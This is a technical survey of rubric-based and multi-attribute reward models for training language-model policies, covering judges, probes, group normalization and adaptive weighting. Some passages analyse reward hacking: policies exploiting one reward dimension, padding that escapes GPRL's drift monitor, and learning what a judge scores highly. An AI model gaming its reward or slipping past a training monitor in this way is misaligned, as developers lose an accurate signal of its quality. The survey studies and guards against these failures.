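With a 7B model, the bonus improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks and raised the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports the higher average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The effect on a policy was larger. A policy trained with this reward model won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only version, and it wrote shorter responses. The bonus made each training step take 26% longer for the 7B reward model and 17% longer for a 32B one.

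The same objection applies to rubrics. CDRRM and Auto-Rubric both accept a rubric if it leads the judge to the labeled winner, which an irrelevant rubric would do half the time by luck. If each of ten attempts were a coin flip, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. Auto-Rubric's revisions are better than coin flips, and adding the check to the revision process raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.1% on RM-Bench, but only from 82.0% to 82.3% on RewardBench 2. Testing each rubric on a second pair of responses to the same prompt would be a stricter check.

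### Criteria that repeat or give away the answer

Generated rubrics often include the same requirement more than once. Suppose the late-delivery rubric gives the date a weight of 3 and has a second criterion, "Says when the parcel will arrive", also with a weight of 3. Email A now scores 7/11 and email B scores 5/11, so the repetition has reversed the ranking, just as a higher weight would.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes testing whether a criterion is redundant by removing it and seeing whether anything changes apart from the points. A prerequisite for another criterion isn't necessarily redundant. Code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two criteria check different things. Correlation alone doesn't make a criterion redundant either. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five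 criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60, which suggests two or three underlying qualities, but each criterion added some information about which work to accept.

Liu and colleagues tested whether criteria were redundant by deleting one to three from each rubric in an existing dataset and retraining the reward model. Accuracy fell from 95.65% by at most 0.42 percentage points. Many of the criteria were not needed to pick the preferred response, although a policy in training might still exploit their absence.

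Auto-Rubric removes repetition by turning each criterion into a vector and choosing a set with a high coding rate, a measure of how many different directions the vectors cover:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

The columns of E are the vectors, n is the number of vectors, and ε is 0.5. For vectors of length one, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion, whose vector is at a right angle to the first, raises it to 1.10. As the judge, Qwen3-32B scored 82.3% on RewardBench 2 with criteria chosen this way and 79.1% with criteria chosen at random.

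*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training so that a policy can't rely on any one of them. If each criterion has a 20% chance of being left out, a requirement that appears twice disappears only 4% of the time. The paper therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) instead keeps near-duplicates. It has a model write criteria from several roles and removes only exact copies, on the grounds that a requirement several roles mention is probably important. That may be true, but giving one criterion a larger weight would express the same importance where a developer could see it.

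Rubrics can also leave out things that matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for including something and 8.6% for avoiding something. After training, a policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but its success on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

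The opposite danger is a criterion that is too informative. CDRRM's generator reads both responses, so it can choose the one it rates higher and write a rule that only that response satisfies. In one example, the prompt asks for the radius of four equal circles around a circle of radius 1, and one generated rule requires the answer 1 + √2. That answer is correct but isn't in the prompt, so the generator must have either solved the problem or taken the answer from a response. If it had taken a wrong answer, the judge would have confirmed the error and cited the rule in support.

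Liu and colleagues try to limit this by instructing the rubric generator to leave out details specific to one answer unless the prompt requires them, and not to infer the winner from any label. Their ablation doesn't isolate the effect of showing the generator both responses. To measure that effect, a developer could compare CDRRM with a generator given only the prompt, or apply each rubric to other responses and check whether it still identifies the good ones.

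Rubrics that depend on the pair can also produce cycles, because the criteria may change from one pair to the next, as they do in the datasets built to test GPM.

### Judge errors and the cost of judging

Even a good rubric needs a reliable judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two language models rate each response from 1 to 5, and the reward gives more weight to the more confident one. A judge counts as more confident when its probabilities are less spread out over the possible ratings. If one judge's average rating is 4 with a variance of 0.25, and the other's is 2 with a variance of 1, weighting each average by the inverse of its variance gives a reward of (4 × 4 + 1 × 2)/5 = 3.6. This helps if confident judges are usually right, but it can't correct a mistake that both make confidently.

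A second judge also adds to the judging, which already takes the most compute. With eight responses to a prompt and seven or eight criteria for each response, checking every criterion separately takes about 60 judgments. The number of rubrics depends on the generator's input.

| Generator reads | Rubrics for eight responses to a new prompt |
|---|---|
| The prompt only | 1 |
| The prompt and one response, as in PaTaRM | 8 |
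| The prompt and two responses, as in CDRRM | 28 for all pairs |
| Earlier preference pairs, as in Auto-Rubric | None |

Xie, Zhao and colleagues tested whether small models could do the judging. They used science questions whose rubrics had 6 to 11 criteria, with GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion as the reference. They read each model's judgment from its written verdict, from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and with a probe. The probe is a linear classifier that predicts GPT-4o's verdict from the frozen model's internal state at the last token. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

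| Qwen3 judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The 1.7B model's internal state evidently contains much more information about whether a response meets a criterion than its written verdicts do. The probe reached 0.805 with only 100 training questions. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model to write verdicts raised their score to 0.708, still well below the probe's. On a second dataset with a simpler, fixed rubric format, however, fine-tuned written verdicts were more accurate than the probe (90.2% against 87.5%).

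Xie, Zhao and colleagues then trained the same 4B policy with different judges, and had GPT-4o grade the results.

| Judge used in training | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.594 |

The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on fixed responses but produced the worst trained policy. This may be because the larger probes gave many responses rewards close to the limit, which left little difference between responses for the policy to learn from.

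The 1.7B probe's lead over the 8B judge's written verdicts is less certain. GPT-4o both labeled the probe's training data and graded the final policies, whereas the 8B judge wasn't trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so some of the lead may come from imitating the grader. In a blind test, people preferred the probe-trained policy's answer to the untrained policy's on 72 of 100 questions, but this test didn't include the policy trained with the 8B judge.

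The time savings are clearer. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with verdicts written by the 8B model, and the labels for training the probe cost about $2.43. The whole training run only shortened from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate responses and update its weights.

The probe was also less accurate outside the conditions it was trained for. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.741 on a larger test set that included responses from two other model families. On medical rubrics, a probe trained on science scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. Labels are cheap enough for a developer to collect a new sample and recheck the probe after changing the subject or the policy.

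## Training a policy when the weights change with the prompt

Prompt-dependent weights affect a policy only through the training algorithm, which rescales rewards before using them. This rescaling can weaken or even reverse the priorities the weights encode.

### Scoring responses against their group

Most of the studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, which samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula. The advantage of response i is

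Aᵢ = (r(x, yᵢ) − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. For each response, it maximizes the smaller of ρᵢAᵢ and clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ, where ρᵢ is the response's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, once a response with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves over the whole run.

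Subtracting the group's mean removes c(x), the constant that comparisons can't determine, because c(x) is the same for every reward in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so tripling every reward on one prompt leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO would therefore discard the information in Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay labels about which prompts matter most. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division and keeps this information.

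### Summing before or after normalizing

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt. A checker scores correctness as 0 or 1, and a judge rates style out of 10.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Style | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Raw scores, summed | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Raw scores, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
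| Normalized scores, summed | −2.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| Normalized scores, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | −1.04 | −0.56 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

If we add the raw scores, a wrong answer ties for the highest total, because the style scores span a range six times as wide as the correctness scores. GRPO would then reinforce responses 2 and 4 equally and discourage response 3, which is correct. Weighting the raw scores by 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style doesn't solve the problem, since response 2 still scores higher than response 3.

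The last two rows normalize each attribute within the group before adding. Correctness becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1) and style becomes (−1.18, 1.18, −0.78, 0.78). With equal weights, the stylish wrong answer still has a slightly positive advantage. With the prompt's weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style, both correct answers have positive advantages and both wrong ones have negative ones. If the prompt asked for a limerick and the gate reversed the weights, the advantages would be −1.14, 0.74, −0.43 and 0.83, so training would reinforce the two stylish responses.

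Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, identify this rule as GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization). GDPO normalizes each attribute within the group, adds the results with the chosen weights, and then rescales the totals over the whole batch of prompts, which doesn't change their order. (Leng and colleagues divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, where G is the number of responses in the group. That would shrink the numbers in the last two rows by 13%.)

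Under GDPO, a gate whose weights sum to one unintentionally gives prompts with lopsided weights more influence on the policy. When two normalized attributes are uncorrelated, as they are here, the standard deviation of their weighted sum is √(w₁² + w₂²). This is 0.71 for equal weights, 0.82 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 1 when one attribute has all the weight, so a prompt can have up to about 40% more influence than one with equal weights.

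### When normalizing magnifies small differences

Normalizing gives an attribute the same spread in every group, even if the responses barely differ on it. Leng and colleagues give an example with groups of eight responses, each scored for correctness and length. If all eight are correct and one has a length reward 0.01 below the rest, that response gets a total of −2.47. If four are correct and the other four are wrong and get no length reward, each wrong response gets −1.87. A trivial difference in length can therefore give a correct response a lower total than a wrong response gets in another group.

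The policies were trained on a mix of mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing. Each task had a main reward, such as correctness, and an additional reward for brevity. Writing also had a score from a reward model. A gate on the main reward stopped a failing response from scoring higher on the additional rewards than on the main one. With Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the additional rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. No single weight was best for both, which is good evidence that weights should depend on the type of prompt.

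Leng and colleagues propose CONCUR, which changes the normalized scores rather than the weights. Within each group, it replaces the scores on an additional reward with the closest scores that satisfy two conditions. A response that does better on the main reward can't score lower on the additional one, and all responses that reach the maximum on the main reward get the same additional score. In the example above, a correctness gate would set the style scores of responses 1 and 2 to zero, and CONCUR would then give responses 3 and 4 equal totals. On mathematics, the result is close to setting the weight of brevity to zero. On writing, few responses reach the maximum, so the additional rewards can still affect the ranking.

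The table gives the average score over 15 benchmarks for CONCUR's default version.

| Starting model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.68 | 54.31 | 58.69 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.90 | 58.35 | 64.01 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.26 | 53.89 | 59.13 |

GDPO beats GRPO on only one of the three models. All the rewards here already run from 0 to 1, so no attribute can dominate as style did in the example, and GDPO has less to correct. CONCUR's gains are more consistent, but it lets even the smallest difference in the main reward outrank the additional rewards. That suits correctness and brevity better than safety and detail on a medication prompt, where a developer may want to trade some of one for more of the other.

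### Whether a larger weight produces more of a quality

Raising an attribute's weight doesn't guarantee that training will improve that attribute. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested this on models that turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. Automatic metrics scored each diagram for syntax, readability and faithfulness to a reference diagram. The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, with a penalty of −1 for an invalid diagram. One version weighted the attributes equally, and the others gave one attribute three times the weight of each of the other two. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with quality averaged over valid diagrams only.

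| Weights | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid diagrams (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Equal, separate implementation | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 |
| Triple weight on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Triple weight on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Triple weight on faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Giving extra weight to syntax or faithfulness lowered all three scores, including the emphasized one. Giving extra weight to readability lowered readability and syntax and left faithfulness unchanged. Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weights are the safest default.

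The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The first two rows use mathematically identical rewards, yet their syntax scores differ by 0.057, slightly more than the drop from emphasizing readability. When Rombach and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, tripling the weight of faithfulness beat the first equal-weight version on all three scores (0.867 against 0.664 for syntax). With Qwen 2.5 14B, emphasizing readability raised it from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered syntax. Differences between training runs could explain much of these results.

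Rombach and colleagues also added the raw scores before normalizing, so a weight of three-fifths didn't necessarily give an attribute three-fifths of the influence. Their weights were the same for every prompt, but a gate has the same problem. A developer who triples the weight of safety on medical prompts should check whether the trained policy's answers to them became safer.

### Normalizing the planes of a preference embedding

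General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL) applies GDPO's kind of normalization to the General Preference Model (GPM), which places each response in several planes and adds up the preferences from each plane. Umer and colleagues keep GPM frozen, use three planes and sample eight responses per prompt. In plane l, GPM scores each response against the other seven, and ŝₗ(i) is the average of those scores for response i. GPRL normalizes these averages within the group and adds them across planes:

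Âₗ(i) = (ŝₗ(i) − mean of ŝₗ) / (standard deviation of ŝₗ)

A(i) = Σₗ λₗ(x) Âₗ(i)

Here λₗ(x) is the scale that GPM's gate assigns to plane l on prompt x. A(i) then replaces the ordinary advantage in GRPO.

GPRL also monitors training for signs that the policy is exploiting one plane. At step t, it computes each plane's share of the total variance in the unnormalized scores, αₗ(t), and compares the shares with those at the start:

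D(t) = Σₗ αₗ(t) log(αₗ(t) / αₗ(0))

When D(t) exceeds 0.2, a controller multiplies each plane's weight by (αₗ(0)/αₗ(t))^0.5, rescales the multipliers so they average 1, and multiplies the KL penalty by 1.5, up to a ceiling. When D(t) falls back below 0.2, the multipliers and the penalty gradually return to their starting values.

Suppose the three planes begin with equal shares and later have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then D is 0.46, so the controller sets the multipliers to 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27 and raises the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.015. If the other two planes stay equal, the first plane's share has to grow from a third to about 65% before the controller acts. If the controller updates at every step, the KL coefficient can reach its ceiling of 0.20 in eight steps but needs about 300 to come back down.

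### What the results support

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct once with GPRL and once with GRPO on a Bradley-Terry reward. Both 8B reward models were trained on the same preference data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the GPRL policy had a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, against 41.92% for the GRPO policy. The GPRL policy also scored higher on MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69) and on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests (37.98 against 35.41).

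GPRL's answers were shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens against 1,893, so it avoided the growth in length that GPM produced with earlier training methods. However, training cut responses off at 512 tokens, so either the reported lengths are in characters or the policies wrote much longer answers in the test than in training.

GPRL's lead is smaller against stronger baselines. Starting from Gemma-2-9B-it, GPRL reached 74.31%. The best earlier result that Umer and colleagues cite for that model is 72.4%, from a policy trained on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM.

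The next table shows how changing one part of GPRL affected the length-controlled win rate after three epochs, or passes through the training prompts.

| Version of GPRL | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 56.51 |
| One plane | 44.21 |
| Two planes | 51.86 |
| Six planes | 55.74 |
| One normalization shared by all planes | 52.34 |
| No controller | 52.84 |
| Controller acts at 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 52.44 |
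| Two responses per prompt instead of eight | 47.83 |

The number of planes matters most. Normalizing each plane separately adds about four points, and with shared normalization the average length rises to 2,104. Two responses per prompt are too few, partly because normalization then turns every plane's advantage into +1 or −1, regardless of the size of the difference. If the planes have equal scales, a response's total depends only on how many of the three planes score it higher.

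The controller seems mainly to let training run longer without harm. After five epochs, the win rate was 56.47% with the controller and 47.82% without it. But the best results were less than a point apart: 56.84% after four epochs with the controller, and 55.92% after two epochs without it. A developer who tested each checkpoint and stopped at the best one would therefore have lost little by not using the controller. With the smaller 2B preference model, the gap between the best results was larger, at 2.5 points.

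It is also unclear how the controller produced its gain at three epochs. The three-epoch run without it ended with D at 0.11, well below the controller's threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.4 should have made the controller act less often, yet that version still beat the one without a controller by 2.8 points. D may have risen briefly during training, or some of the difference may be chance.

Umer and colleagues did not test prompt-dependent weights in their main experiments. The method's formula includes λₗ(x), but they switched off the gate and set every scale to 1. The 14.6-point lead over GRPO therefore comes from using several planes, normalizing them separately and controlling drift.

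### The claim to resist reward hacking

Umer and colleagues argue that a single reward invites the policy to exploit whichever quality the reward model is most sensitive to, and that GPRL's structure resists this. Their supporting proposition compares a balanced policy with one that does better on a single plane and worse on all the others. It concludes that the balanced policy has the higher total advantage if

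weighted losses on the other planes > weighted gain on the exploited plane

The proposition's condition is its conclusion rearranged. Any weighted sum has the same property, including ArmoRM's reward, and the proposition doesn't establish how often the condition holds. If all scales equal 1, an exploitative response with advantages of 2.0, −0.5 and −0.5 on the three planes totals 1.0, while a balanced response with 0.3 on each totals 0.9, so training favours the exploitative response.

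The paper contrasts this with a scalar reward that already scores the exploitative policy higher, so that GRPO would reinforce that policy. But GPRL would reinforce it too whenever its total score for that policy is higher. GPRL's final advantage is also one number per response, and a large enough gain on one plane can outweigh losses on the rest.

Normalization does limit that gain. In a group of eight, no response can have an advantage above √7, or about 2.65, on any plane. A reward model that gives extremely high scores to one unusual kind of text can therefore do less damage than it would if GPRL added the raw scores. GRPO applies the same limit to the total, but it normalizes after adding the scores, when one attribute may already dominate.

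The drift monitor measures differences between responses to the same prompt, so it can't detect padding when all the responses are equally padded. While only some are padded, the plane that tracks length may account for a growing share of the variance, and the controller will reduce that plane's weight. Once all eight are equally padded, the plane's share falls, and if another plane's share has grown enough to trigger the controller, the weight on length goes up. Comparing the responses with a fixed set from the original policy would reveal the padding.

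### Priorities and progress

GPM's scales and ArmoRM's weights represent what people want for a given prompt. The controller's multipliers depend on the state of training, so they can change for the same prompt even when people's preferences haven't. Several other methods also adjust weights based on the state of training, mostly for rubrics. They differ in how far the adjustment can override the original priorities.

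Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, start from the observation that policies soon satisfy easy criteria, such as fluency, and then have little left to gain from them. For each group of responses, their method estimates how fully the policy satisfies criterion k. The estimate, Pₖ, is the average score on that criterion as a share of the maximum, with more weight on responses that have a higher overall reward. The new weight is proportional to

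wₖ × (1 − Pₖ)²

apart from a small constant that keeps it above zero. If two criteria start with equal weights and have P = 0.9 and P = 0.5, the new weights are 0.04 and 0.96.

Averaged over six benchmarks, Focal Reward scored higher than the best fixed weights by 2.19 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.38 for Qwen3-8B and 2.50 for Qwen3-30B. The paper says that Focal Reward won all 18 comparisons, but this counts the better of its two versions in each comparison. Fixed weights that GPT-4o had predicted for the criteria changed the average by −0.24, +0.63 and +0.89 points relative to uniform weights, for the three models in the same order. Tracking the policy's progress therefore helped more in these tests than estimating the criteria's importance in advance.

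But a criterion can be nearly satisfied and still matter more than any other. Suppose safety and detail have equal weights on a medication prompt. Seven responses score 10 for safety and 5 for detail, and the eighth scores 0 for safety and 6 for detail. With fixed weights, the unsafe response scores 3 and loses to the others, which score 7.5. With Focal Reward, because nearly all the responses are safe, the formula gives P = 0.97 for safety and 0.50 for detail, and the weight of safety falls to about 0.003. The unsafe response then scores 5.98 and beats the other seven, which score 5.02.

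Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, guard against this. They sort criteria into four levels of severity, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and give each level a higher base weight than the one below. They also group criteria by how they change when one fact in the prompt changes. After each stage of training, the weight of group g becomes

base weight × e^τ, where τ increases by η × (error rate of group g − average error rate)

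Suppose that should-have criteria have a base weight of 2 and an error rate of 60%, must-have criteria have a base weight of 4 and an error rate of 20%, and η is 1. One update changes the weights to 2.44 and 3.27. A second identical update would change them to 2.98 and 2.68. MetaRubric doesn't allow the second update, because frequent failures can bring the weight of a should-have criterion closer to that of a must-have criterion but not above it.

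On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, MetaRubric was 6.0 to 20.4 points more accurate than GRPO with a static judge, depending on the model. But several training algorithms that don't use changing weights also beat GRPO by a wide margin. MetaRubric led the best of them by 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 0.2 for Qwen3-8B and 1.2 for Gemma-e2b. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 questions, so the 0.2-point lead is a single question. Each result comes from one training run.

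Besides changing weights, MetaRubric rewrites unclear criteria and gives credit only if the response contains and supports what a criterion requires. Fan and Yoon added this check after deleting the required content from 1,000 responses and finding that GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credit it had given before. GPT-5.4-mini still gave 69.8%. Such errors would also affect Focal Reward, because it would reduce the weight of a requirement that the judge wrongly marked as met.

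Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy from scratch with the final rubric, including its adjusted weights and wording. The new policy scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, compared with 13.02 for MetaRubric itself and 10.56 for GRPO with a static judge. The final weights reflected what the first policy was still getting wrong late in training rather than what users value, so they were probably a poor guide for a policy that had yet to learn the basics.

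Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, combine both kinds of weight explicitly. A judge compares every pair of eight responses on each criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. A criterion gets more weight if its win rates are spread out and less if they closely follow those of another criterion:

dₖ = σₖ × Σⱼ (1 − correlation between criteria k and j)

where σₖ is the spread after rescaling the win rates to run from 0 to 1. Suppose three criteria have spreads of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the third. Spread alone would give weights of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The formula gives 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, because the first two criteria largely repeat each other. MatrixReward then mixes these weights with importance weights written for the prompt, in proportions that it recalculates for each group.

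In the medication example, safety and detail separate the responses equally well, so the two weights from the formula are equal. The mixing rule then depends only on the importance weights, and the unsafe response loses as long as safety has the larger importance weight.

With Qwen3-8B, MatrixReward averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.24 when it used only the importance weights and 55.62 for GDPO. The 2.78-point difference is the better measure of what the changing weights contribute, because GDPO also differs in scoring responses one at a time instead of in pairs. MatrixReward's final step measures each response's distance from the best and worst results in the group. Replacing that step with an ordinary weighted average lowered the score by 3.19 points, more than removing the changing weights did. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmarks,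 so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Training used 2.00 billion judge tokens, against 0.07 billion for methods that score each response once.

| Method | What raises a criterion's weight | Fixed weights → changing weights | Can a minor criterion overtake a major one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal Reward | Low scores among the better responses | 58.64 → 60.02 (Qwen3-8B, six benchmarks) | Yes |
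| MetaRubric | A high error rate in its group | 10.56 → 13.02 (Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard; other parts also differ) | No |
| MatrixReward | Responses that differ on it in a way other criteria don't capture | 60.24 → 63.02 (Qwen3-8B, four benchmarks) | Yes, depending on the mix |

Adjusting the weights doesn't always help. SAW, which adjusts each weight according to how much its reward varies across the batch, scored 1.8 points higher than GDPO in Shen and colleagues' main test but 2.0 points lower when they used Qwen2.5-7B. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, SAW scored slightly lower than GDPO on two models and slightly higher on the third.

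A developer who wants both kinds of weight can store them as separate factors, wₖ(x) for priorities and mₖ(t) for progress, and train on their product. The policy optimizes this product, so mₖ(t) should return to 1 before training ends. The developer should compare checkpoints using wₖ(x) alone, because a change in mₖ(t) can change the training reward even when the responses are no better or worse.

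## Judging whether the added structure is worth its cost

Several comparisons in the earlier sections, including the one between ArmoRM and its Bradley-Terry baseline, changed more than one thing at once. To find out what each piece of structure contributes, a developer should add one piece at a time and keep the data, the base model and the tuning effort the same.

### Controls for a finished model

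| Test | If there is little difference | If there is a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model against plain Bradley-Terry on the same data | The structure doesn't improve the ranking | Some part of the structure helps |
| Gate against fitted fixed weights | The weights don't need to vary | Varying the weights helps on familiar kinds of prompt |
| Gate against the same gate with shuffled prompts | The gate's response to the prompt has little effect on the ranking | The gate tells prompts apart, but may still be no better than fixed weights |
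| Verdicts on reversal pairs, before and after the change of context | The model misses changes in what the user wants | The model responds to them, if paraphrases have much less effect |
| Familiar prompts against families held out of training | What the gate learned carries over | The gate relies on features of familiar prompts |

A fair comparison requires tuning the plain Bradley-Terry model as much as the model it is compared with. Most of GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry with a 2B base model disappeared when Huang and colleagues retrained both.

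Separating a real gain from chance also takes several training runs. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained five copies of each model they compared, with matching random seeds. Retraining a single configuration changed the order of 15% to 19% of response pairs. When two models order a pair differently, exactly one agrees with the label. If they differ on 16% of n test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is therefore about √(0.16/n). On 3,000 pairs, roughly the size of RewardBench, that is 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence even before allowing for variation between training runs. Two very accurate models disagree less often, which makes small differences between them easier to detect.

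The second control should use fixed weights fitted to the same comparisons, because a plain average of the attributes is too easy to beat. Among the models discussed so far, MiCRo's mixture with constant weights is the closest to this control.

To shuffle the gate's prompts, the developer computes

R = Σ wₖ(x′) sₖ(x, y)

where x′ is a different prompt, chosen at random. The attribute scores still use the right prompt. No published study appears to have run this test on a gate. The nearest equivalent changes the prompt for the whole reward model. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this with reward models that pick the best of several solutions to a maths problem. Cutting off part of the question made little difference, while pairing solutions with the wrong questions hurt most. The models therefore notice when a solution doesn't match its question, but that doesn't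 mean they use the question to check the solution. Shuffling only the gate's input avoids this difficulty.

The drop in performance after shuffling overstates how much a gate improves on fixed weights. In the earlier maths and medication example, the gate gave the preferred response a log-odds lead of 2.4 on both prompts. If labelers always choose that response, the loss is 0.09 with the gate and 0.69 with equal fixed weights. After shuffling, half of the prompts get the wrong weights, and the average loss is 1.29. Shuffling therefore raises the loss by 1.20, but the gate's loss is only 0.61 lower than that of fixed weights. Shuffling overstates the improvement in general because, with the attribute scores held constant, the loss is convex in the weights. Random weights can't do better on average than the mean of those weights, and fitted fixed weights do at least as well as the mean on the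 data used to fit them.

The developer should also shuffle prompts within a topic, since a gate may have learned little else.

The Reasonable Preference Reversal data provides reversal pairs, but a model trained on it should also be tested on pairs from other sources and on contexts that call for bad answers.

The last control excludes a family of prompts, such as legal questions, from the gate's training. If the gate does better than fixed weights on familiar prompts but worse on legal ones, the developer could use the fixed weights whenever a prompt looks unfamiliar. Judges have a similar weakness, as the science-trained probe's results on medical rubrics showed.

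### Testing the score in the way it will be used

All these tests compare responses to the same prompt. That suits a reward model used to train a policy or choose the best of several answers. A developer who uses the scores to filter a dataset also needs them to be comparable across prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer, where people rated responses from 0 to 4. They trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating, then kept the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts. The 1.7B model without the term ranked responses within a prompt slightly better, at 76.1% against 75.3%, but the responses it kept had an average rating 0.118 points lower. Assigning the averages to the wrong prompts lowered the average rating by a similar amount, 0.111 points, so the benefit came from the correct averages,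 not just from adding a term.

They also took six existing reward models and subtracted each prompt's average score, computed on a separate set of responses. This leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, yet the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't determine a prompt's overall score level, but the levels they learned evidently contained useful information. A developer who adds a gate should check that it hasn't made these levels less informative.

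When a reward model is used for policy training, the trained policy's performance determines whether the added structure is worthwhile. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for the real objective, and the most accurate probe discussed in the section on rubrics produced the worst trained policy.

### Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the response

A reward model can fit most of its training data without using the prompt. Each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so the model can lower its loss by learning which response looks better in general. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, measure how far this has happened by splitting the reward into two parts:

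r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₂ is the prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and r₁ is the prompt-related part.

For two fixed responses, let Δr(x) be the difference between their rewards on prompt x. The prompt-free difference Δr₂ is the number that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂) = ½

After subtracting Δr₂, the remainder favours neither response on average. The left side of the equation falls as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search finds Δr₂ without training another model.

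In the first section's example, "Canberra" scored 1.2 higher than the paragraph when the user wanted one word and 1.6 lower when the user wanted to hear about the city. If these are the only two prompts and both are equally likely, Δr₂ is −0.2, and the prompt-related differences are 1.4 and −1.4. A model that largely ignored the prompt might instead give score differences of −1.5 and −1.7. Δr₂ would then be −1.6, and the prompt-related differences would be only 0.1 and −0.1.

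Averaging the rewards would be simpler, but a few prompts could dominate the result. Mao and colleagues imagine one response that scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and another that scores 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest. A plain average puts the first response ahead by 999, although the second scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. The formula above gives about −1, which is a better summary.

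The average gives more weight to prompts that are likely to produce both responses, so the result is hard to interpret when the responses reveal their prompt. If only one prompt could plausibly have led to them, the formula assigns the entire difference to the prompt-free part, even for a model that uses the prompt perfectly.

A cruder check, which avoids the weighting, is to replace the prompts with random ones. Mao and colleagues did this with the training data of QRM-Llama3-8B, an existing reward model, and the differences in reward stayed centred around their original values. This is a warning sign but doesn't prove a fault, because neither response answers an unrelated prompt, so it is reasonable to prefer the better written one. Reversal pairs provide clearer evidence because the correct verdict has to change with the prompt.

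Mao and colleagues also use the split during training. When the prompt-free difference strongly favours the chosen response, the model can already get the label right without the prompt. Their method trains on such pairs only after those with small or negative prompt-free differences. They tested it with a 1B Llama model on two altered versions of SHP, a public preference dataset.

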